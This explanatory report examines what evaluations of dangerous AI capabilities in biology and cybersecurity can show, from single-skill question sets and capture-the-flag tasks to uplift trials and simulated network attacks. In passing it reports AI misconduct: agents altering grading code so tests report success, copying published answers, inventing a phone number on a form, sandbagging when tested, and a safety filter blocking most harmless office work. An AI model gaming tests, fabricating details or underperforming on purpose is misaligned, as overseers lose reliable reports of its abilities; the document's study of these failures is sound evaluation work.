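# From test success to real-world harm: what evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities show

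## What a capability test can claim

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm. Most such tests concern biology (help with dangerous pathogens), cybersecurity (finding weaknesses in software and breaking into networks) or autonomy (carrying on long projects without human help). Developers run them before releasing a model, and independent research groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. Developers' safety policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections, and developers use evaluations to help decide whether a model has reached one. As Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California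 require public reporting of safety evaluations.

Readers of a test result usually want to know whether the model makes real harm more likely. Each test shows something narrower, and how much narrower depends on the kind of test. The kinds are easier to tell apart in a harmless task than in an attack, so the example here is a car engine that will not start.

### Four results from one repair

*Component success* means that a model does one step, or answers one kind of question, that the whole job needs, such as naming a car's faulty part from a list of symptoms. *End-to-end completion* means that a model carries out the whole sequence in a test environment. In a simulated garage, for example, it finds the fault, orders the part, fits it and starts the engine. *Real-world completion* means that a model does the same outside a test, with a car that broke down in ordinary use and a real garage.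 The bolts may have rusted, and the supplier may send the wrong part. *Uplift* is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what the same people would achieve with other tools, such as a repair manual and a search engine.

These results do not form a single scale because they differ in three properties that vary separately: how much of the task was done, how real the setting was, and what the result was compared with (its *comparator*). For example, researchers can measure uplift on a single step by timing novices who change a spark plug with and without a model. A model can also direct the repair of a stranger's car without anyone checking whether the stranger would have managed with the manual.

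| Result | How much of the task | How real the setting | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the faulty part from a written description | One step | Written question | Answer key only |
| Model repairs an engine in a simulated garage | All of it | Simulation | None |
| Model directs the repair of a stranger's car | All of it | Real | None |
| Novices change a spark plug with a model | One step | Workshop arranged for the test | Novices with a manual |
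| Novices repair a donated engine with a model | All of it | Workshop arranged for the test | Novices with a manual |

A test can be realistic without showing how reliably an AI system succeeds or how hard the task is for people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent (a model equipped with tools and left to act over many steps) had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where certain credentials were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The run cost about $1,000, of which development accounted for $25 and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether the review had finished. The experiment used the live App Store and Apple's own review process, so it shows that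 an agent can do this job under real conditions. But it was a single run with no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed or whether a person would have found the task hard.

A test's realism is also easy to misjudge from how it looks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) ties the openness of a setting to what an action can affect. A detailed generated landscape may be part of a simulator that is easily reset, while a short software command may reach a real bank's systems.

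### The arithmetic of chains

Testing a whole task costs much more than testing its steps, so there is a standing temptation to test the steps and infer the rest. The simplest inference assumes that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For 32 steps, which happens to be the length of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that a later section describes:

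0.95³² ≈ 0.19 and 0.99³² ≈ 0.72

Raising the success rate on each step by four percentage points nearly quadruples the chance of finishing the task. A model needs a success rate of about 97.9% per step to finish half the time, and about 99.7% to finish 90% of the time. A test of 100 questions cannot reliably distinguish those two rates, so even if every assumption holds, a near-perfect score on a component does not show how likely the model is to finish the whole task.

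The same idea applies to time. If an agent runs a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive sample. On this assumption, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. By the same formula, the length for 99% success is about one seventieth of the length for 50% success. The task lengths in headlines about 50% success are therefore much longer than those an agent can be trusted to complete.

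The assumptions rarely hold, though, and the resulting errors can go in either direction. Suppose the model can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first. The failure rate per step drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. But if the first try failed because the model lacks the information needed to remove a part, the second fails for the same reason, and the chance stays at 19%. Alternative routes also help only if they avoid the original problem. A seized bolt matters less if the mechanic can reach the part from below, unless the bolt there has seized too.

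The chance of finishing can also rise when failures at different steps tend to fall in the same attempts. A model that understood 95% of engine types completely and the rest not at all would score 95% on every step and finish 95% of repairs. Scores of 98% on 31 steps and zero on one also average about 95%, but a model with those scores would never finish a repair unless it could work around the step it always fails.

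Experiments on harmless tasks have found success rates both above and below what multiplying single-step rates predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked business-software jobs. Success fell from 93% on single jobs to 74% on chains of 20, which was still 33 points above the prediction from the single-job rates. The 74% leaves out the 8% of chain trials in groups that no model passed; with those included, it was 61%. The design of the chains probably accounts for some of the gap between the 74% and the prediction. Later jobs depend on earlier ones only in places, and successful runs on the longest chains took a median of 14 calls to the software, so not all 20 steps were necessary. Of the failed runs, 77% had brought the system to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

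In other work, long runs succeed less often than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with duration than it would if steps were independent, and attributes this to correlated errors across steps. Correlation alone would not cause the faster fall, as the engine types show. It occurs when steps late in a run go worse than the same steps would in a fresh test, and when an early error reduces the chance of recovery. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports evidence of both. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

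Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced how errors led to failure in 95 runs, using a language model to annotate them. The error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. One agent, which had to ask a colleague a question, renamed its own account to the colleague's name, wrote to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover, but it does explain why clean tests of single steps can miss these failures.

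A score on one component of a task sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on performance of the whole task. At least one published standard rejects component scores as evidence of a whole capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates a test of "autonomous replication" (a model copying and running itself elsewhere) as insufficient if it consists of isolated subtasks that nobody has joined up. Inferring the parts from the whole is safer. If a model repaired an engine unaided, it completed, at least once, every step that its approach required.

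### Measuring uplift

If 30 of 100 novices get the engine running with a model, and 20 of 100 others from the same pool do so with only a manual and the internet, the uplift is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, or, as a ratio, 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. Neither number can be calculated from the model's own score, because a model that gets 60% on a written exam about engines could produce the same results as one that gets 95%. Novices may ask the wrong question, misread a good answer, or fail at a physical step that needs no knowledge, and the other group may find the same advice online.

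The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, cites evidence for this worry. In one study, a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people did with it. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks, so uplift can be negative.

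Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want the ratio to be the standard measure of harmful uplift:

*U* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

They ask for three conditions in every study: people alone, the model alone, and the two together. The model-alone condition helps show whether people are collaborating with the model or merely passing on its work. If the model alone repaired 40 engines in 100 and novices with the model repaired 30, *U* would still be 1.5, but the novices would have done worse with the model than it did without them.

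The ratio has no units, so one can compare it across tasks, but it hides the absolute size of the effect. Going from 2 successes in 100 to 3 is also a ratio of 1.5, but among 1,000 people who try, it means 10 extra successes, compared with 100 in the engine example. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a wholly new capability. In a small study, this can too easily happen by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 2%, a control group of 50 will record no successes more than a third of the time.

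Sample size matters for the engine trial too. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to +22, so the trial is compatible with no uplift and with uplift twice the reported figure. The researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, and the median study had 110 participants in total. A finding of "no significant difference" from a trial of that size is weak reassurance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless and then show that the true effect is smaller.

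Measured uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described control groups with basic internet search, with access to human experts, and with other software. The same model could show large uplift over a library, some over a search engine and none over last year's model, and all three results would be correct. This also applies to the Active Site trial, described in a later section, which gave laboratory novices real work to do. The meaning of "uplift" varies too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents three uses of the word. RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK institute uses it for help for bad actors, and a 2024 OpenAI document uses it for a change from one model version to the next, with no people involved.

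### What success and failure establish

A model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the test may be at fault. *Elicitation* is the effort, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. If they give the model too little time or leave out tools it needs, its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

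Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from an earlier generation of models. In a first evaluation on one class of software weakness, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about a testing configuration.

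Newer models need less hand-built support but make more use of computing time, and allowing too little of it has become the main way to underrate them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for the UK AI Security Institute, with limits set in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average. On the software test SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit is already generous, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks (security exercises in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string), all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores probably understate what they could do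 with a higher limit.

Generous elicitation can also overestimate what a model can do. In half of the main runs, and in all the cybersecurity runs, the researchers told the model whether each submission was correct. Some real tasks provide similar feedback, as when a mechanic repairs an engine and sees whether it starts. Many provide none, and a score that relies on such feedback overstates what the model would do without it.

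Succeeding at a task once is also different from succeeding reliably. When Wan and colleagues gave each model five tries at the same task and counted any success, the 19 models scored within seven points of each other. When they required all five tries to succeed, the spread was 44 points. Which measure matters for harm depends on the situation. An intruder who can keep trying all week without being noticed needs only an occasional success, while one who faces active defenders may get a single try.

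Barnett and Thiergart think a test cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, at least with present methods, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. They allow one exception in principle. For misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at getting the ability out of the model, and testers who can switch off a model's refusals or retrain it have an advantage. They doubt that current evaluations meet even this standard. The exception seems the right way to read any rule-out claim (a statement that a model lacks a capability because it failed a test). Such a claim holds against opponents who put in less effort than the testers did, and it weakens as tools improve after the test. If the model's weights are public, the testers lose their advantage because attackers can also remove refusals and retrain the model.

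A model's ability to do something also differs from its *propensity*, or tendency, to do it. A mechanic who can disable the brakes on a customer's car almost never does. Safeguards (the refusals, filters and access limits on a released model) are meant to prevent some abilities from being used. Wan and colleagues tested a further model whose provider's safety filter blocked 87.8% of its runs on harmless office work. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed, so counting every refusal as a failure would have made a very able model look useless. In cases of misuse, the human user supplies the intention, and the question is whether the safeguards hold. The model's own propensities matter when it acts as an agent on its own, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

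### From test tasks to real ones

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart describe the basic problem as one of sampling. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. Pollsters can estimate a country's opinions because they draw respondents from that country, whereas test designers pick tasks that they can specify exactly, grade automatically and run safely. Adding more questions of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of how the model does on such questions, not of how it would do on real tasks.

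Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They give several reasons. Some tests do not measure the ability they name, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by a shortcut or may have seen the questions in training. A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly in use. Models that researchers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, with errors such as endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will be used.

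Bengio and colleagues find that tests mostly overstate how useful models are in practice. We cannot assume the same of tests for danger. Kapoor and colleagues list reasons that scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to grade is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. But an agent that could do the job may fail a test because of a website's robot check or a limit on requests, obstacles that a person helping it could quickly clear.

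Whether a feature of a test is a flaw depends on the claim the test is meant to support. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit. A tight limit makes the test an invalid measure of what the model can do. The test is still a valid measure of one product running with that limit, although it is uncertain whether anyone will use the product that way.

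The same problem is worse in trials with people, because no one can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. These trials need a proxy, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating proxies by checking how well results on one task predict results on similar tasks, and suggest that the prediction should account for at least a quarter of the variation. That would be better than guessing, but it could leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task itself would still be untested. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the pathways a study left out.

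These gaps multiply when an argument combines several results. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each be well supported while the inference that joins them is not. Suppose one study finds that a model answers engine questions as well as a mechanic, and another finds that novices given a different AI assistant repair more lawnmowers. Even if both are right, they do not establish that novices using the first model will repair more cars, because the studies involved different models and different machines. Linking the two results requires separate evidence. Reynolds gives a real example from legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of invented answers because of how they had built it. When researchers later tested such tools, they found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

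## Tests of single skills

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Tests of single skills fit into that time because software can run and grade most of them. In biology these tests are mostly sets of questions, and in cybersecurity they are mostly capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). Passing either kind of test is a component success, but both kinds leave out much of the real task.

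### Questions about laboratory work

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, explains how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

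Models answer either in their own words or by choosing from a list. Some of SecureBio's tests use a multiple-response format, in which a model has to select all the correct answers, so guessing helps much less than in ordinary multiple choice. A random guesser gets everything right about 3% of the time when there are five statements to accept or reject, compared with 20% when exactly one of five options is correct.

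Even expert virologists do poorly on the VCT, averaging 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% before its limited release in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Both models outscored every expert who had taken the test.

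According to SecureBio, human scores were low because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models seem to have learned it from their training data. If so, a high score shows that a model gives the advice a group of specialists would agree on. The test doesn't measure whether that advice would rescue the experiment, because nobody carries it out. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is no longer obvious that the key is right on those.

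LAB-Bench covers biology research more broadly. It tests finding information in papers and databases, reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences, and correcting laboratory procedures. For the last of these, the designers introduced errors into published procedures, and the model has to work out from a described result which step needs to change. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that this part has 82 questions, all multiple-choice.

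*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original test was simplified for easy grading and for the weaker models of its time. The original offered multiple-choice answers, put DNA sequences directly into the question, and showed figures on their own instead of inside a paper. On several parts of it, models now score close to the maximum or better than people. The new test has more than 1,900 tasks, requires open answers, and often requires the model to find or open the source itself. Scores on it were 26 to 46 points lower, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of that drop comes from harder material, such as longer procedures, so it doesn't measure the effect of the format alone. Still, a near-perfect score on the original was a poor guide to performance on similar work under more realistic conditions.

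All these questions begin after someone has noticed a problem, decided which details matter and written them down. In a laboratory, the person who is stuck has to do that and then carry out the advice by hand. SecureBio concedes that asking a detailed question about a failed experiment already takes some expertise. But it argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced help. This is plausible, but the VCT can't test whether novices can get that far, because every question starts at that point. The gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work remains a significant constraint, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's review *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*.

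### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Most public multiple-choice tests of risky biological knowledge have reached that point, with the VCT an exception, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

A model that scores 54% on the VCT can still improve a great deal, but it already beats every expert in the comparison, so its developer cannot cite the test as evidence that the model knows less than a virologist. The choice of comparator also affects how a score is interpreted. On the VCT and a related test, the model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored no better than other open models and about as well as human experts. The first comparison suggests that releasing the model adds little risk, while the second suggests that models of this kind already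 give expert-level answers.

The related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. Five leading models scored within one point of each other on it, all above the experts, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The models may be equally able, or they may all have answered the questions that anyone can answer and differ in ways the test doesn't measure. Only a harder test can show which explanation is right. A second version of the VCT came out in July 2026, but it has 107 questions and no images, so scores on it aren't directly comparable with scores on the first version.

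### Capture-the-flag tasks

CTFs are easy to grade because the solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which is either right or wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its CTFs into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's model completed such tasks 73% of the time. AISI averaged five runs, each with a limit of 50 million tokens.

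Percentages from different CTF suites are hard to compare because the scoring rules differ. AISI's figure is an average over single attempts. OpenAI has reported how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, according to the appendix of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Under OpenAI's rule, a model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 72%, almost the same as Mythos Preview's average on AISI's expert tasks.

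CTFs remove much of the uncertainty of a real intrusion. The solver knows that a usable weakness exists, whereas someone examining a real system may be looking for a flaw that isn't there. The target is small and self-contained, and no defender responds. AISI cautions that even its expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks join dozens of steps across several machines. It uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to study those longer sequences. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who describes what current tests cover as "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals". Slater says Armadin's own agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and he considers those benchmarks useless. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion,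 but AISI's own results show the same problem at the top of its scale.

### The length of cyber tasks

AISI also expresses its results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that it estimates a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, and the model may take more or less time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

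The direction of the trend is well supported. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The latest time horizons are much less certain, because AISI can't calculate the task length at which a model would start to fail if it hardly ever fails on the tasks available. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit.

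AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task for this measurement, far below the 50 million in its harder CTF runs, so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do on these tasks. AISI's estimates apply only to tasks similar to those in its suite, so they could still overstate what the models would do on real ones. AISI also timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

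### Flaws in real software

Some tests use software that people actually use instead of code with a planted weakness. This addresses one objection to CTFs, that their code is artificial, but the model still doesn't have to get into a defended organisation.

| Task | Software | What the model knows at the start | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | Made or adapted for an exercise | A weakness exists | Whether real software has a usable weakness |
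| Exploiting a known flaw | Real | A description of the flaw | Finding the flaw, and reaching a system that still has it |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Real | The code, but not whether it has a flaw | Using the flaw against a defended organisation |

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and assessed finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them. For exploiting, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, partly because some used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. Newer tests, on which the models were not close to the maximum, then showed a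 large gap.

Epoch AI had no unsaturated public benchmark for finding software flaws, so it looked at the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. These organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An older model would probably also have found many flaws in a search on that scale, and there was no comparison with one on the same budget.

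Reports from individual projects are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one.

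Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear. The most likely gains in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These gains could matter a good deal, because people have to check a model's reports.

Epoch AI relied on its tests leaving room for higher scores, and later models have already used up some of that room. ExploitBench, one of the newer tests in its index, gives models descriptions of known flaws in real software and scores how far they get in exploiting them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September 2026, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that apply to the released model. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4%. The test's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70%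 of its flaws allow the outcome that counts as success, so if OpenAI used the full set, Astra succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the flaws where success was possible.

FrontierCyber, a test from the security lab Irregular, comes closer to the real problem because it uses real systems in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the challenges in the group that Irregular had predicted would be hardest. These results are strong evidence of progress between the two models, and the unsolved challenges leave room to measure progress in the next one. The results don't show how often Astra would succeed against an organisation that was watching for intruders.

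### Scores that misstate ability

A score records whether a model produced the right output, and the log of the run records how. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects cases in which agents passed a test without using the skill it was meant to measure. On Cybench, a public set of CTFs, agents found write-ups online that contained the exact answers. The grader counted these runs as successes because the flags were correct, but the agents had only shown that they could search the web. In other evaluations, agents altered the grading code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done.

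Tests can also underestimate models, and someone who reads only the scores could conclude that a model lacks a skill it has. Researchers raised performance on one cyber evaluation by 10% by installing software packages missing from the test's default setup. AISI found that it had underestimated models on a cyber evaluation because some refused the task and others quietly stopped working on it.

The same paper shows how large such errors can be with a case study of an airline customer-service test, which doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. The researchers found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share that agents passed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10 tasks both before and after, so nearly all the faulty tasks had counted as failures. The correction is itself biased towards a higher score, because the researchers looked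 for unfair failures and not for undeserved passes. Reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had flagged 24, of which 20 were on the researchers' list.

Refusals also make scores hard to interpret in biology. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the HPCT, so SecureBio also calculates scores from only the questions that a model answers. On that measure, Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everything. But Opus 4's score is based on less than a tenth of the test, and those questions may have been easier than the rest.

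### What a component score supports

Low scores used to support safety arguments. If a harmful project requires a skill that a model lacks even after a serious attempt at elicitation, the model can't complete the project unaided, and a person using it has to get the skill elsewhere. Until recently, METR explains, companies could point to biology tests on which models did worse than experts to help rule out risks. Models now outperform experts on most of those tests. METR puts the cost of building the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. It notes that if much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models had not caught up with experts, that value can disappear within months.

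A high score is weaker evidence for the opposite argument. It shows that people can get help with one necessary step, at least if they can use the model without effective safeguards, but that step may not have been what was holding them back. In the Active Site trial, AI showed signs of helping novices with individual laboratory steps but had no significant effect on whether they completed the full set of core tasks.

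## Whole attacks in simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network built for multi-step attacks, and a model that reaches its goal in one has achieved end-to-end completion. AISI has run models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra on its own ranges, so its results show how quickly this ability has grown. In March 2026, no model had finished either of the two ranges AISI had reported on. By December, two models had finished a harder range in every completed run.

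### What a range adds to a CTF

Unlike a CTF, a range has many machines, and what the model gains on one determines what it can try on the next. The model has to decide where to go, keep track of what it has learned over many hours, and notice when an earlier conclusion was wrong. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public CTFs to building its own ranges, with various operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

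Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the failures that such tests can reveal. Models often do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. For a model working alone, however, these failures suggest that single-task tests can overestimate its ability to carry out a whole attack, because they can hide its failure to combine its skills.

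GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges but never finished Zero Energy, the range AISI introduced in December. Zero Energy is also a much harder target, so having to join the steps together probably explains only part of the difference.

AISI's three ranges differ in size, in their defences and in how much help the designers gave the attacker.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
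|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A small company's network | An industrial control system and connected IT systems | The IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Planned route | 32 steps | 7 steps | None |
| Where the model starts | Inside the network | Inside the network | With internal access, because of a setup error |
| Defences | Weak, nobody responding | Weak, nobody responding | Stronger automated controls, nobody responding |
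| First reported completion | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In March 2026, AISI published its first large comparison, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run, which had a higher limit, completed 22 of the 32 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got beyond three.

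The steps vary in length. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole range and about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run. That run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured in human time.

A month later, AISI put the human time for The Last Ones at 20 hours instead of 14, without explaining the change. The March figure is for "a human expert" and the April figure is for "humans", so AISI may have had a different level of skill in mind, or it may have revised its estimate. Both are estimates for the same 32 steps, and there is no published reason to prefer either. They are best treated as a range of 14 to 20 hours, or roughly two working days. The choice of figure affects the comparison with the cost of a human expert, but not the completion rates.

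In the April report, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, followed by Opus 4.6 with an average of 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the result provides little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

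By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but models first completed it later, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the relative difficulty of different ranges.

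AISI points out that its estimate of what the best models can do can change with a later version of the same model. The warning is right, but the rise from three completions to six is weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are some further evidence for the newer version.

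### What larger token budgets buy

A run on a range can use far more text than a model can process at once. McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed AISI's data from The Last Ones, describe a closely similar set-up in which the model summarises its earlier work whenever the record grows too long, then continues from the summary. On the range, the software showed the model whether it had reached the final goal but not how many of the 32 steps it had completed.

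The March study found that progress grew "log-linearly" with the token budget: each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, which draws on the full study, gives Opus 4.6's average at the higher limit as 15.6 steps. The extra tokens therefore added about six steps for Opus 4.6, compared with the roughly eight steps that eighteen months of new models had added at the lower limit.

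Raising the token limit takes money but no technical skill, and the best Opus 4.6 run at 100 million tokens cost only about $80. But a bigger budget is an inefficient substitute for a better model. If each further tenfold increase in tokens had kept adding six steps, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, costing tens of thousands of dollars per run. Mythos Preview finished the range within the original limit of 100 million tokens.

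As on the CTFs, no model's progress had levelled off at the token limit, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens. A test with a small token budget can miss much of the progress between model generations, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across the whole range of budgets. Such results suggest what attackers with little money could do, as well as what well-funded ones could.

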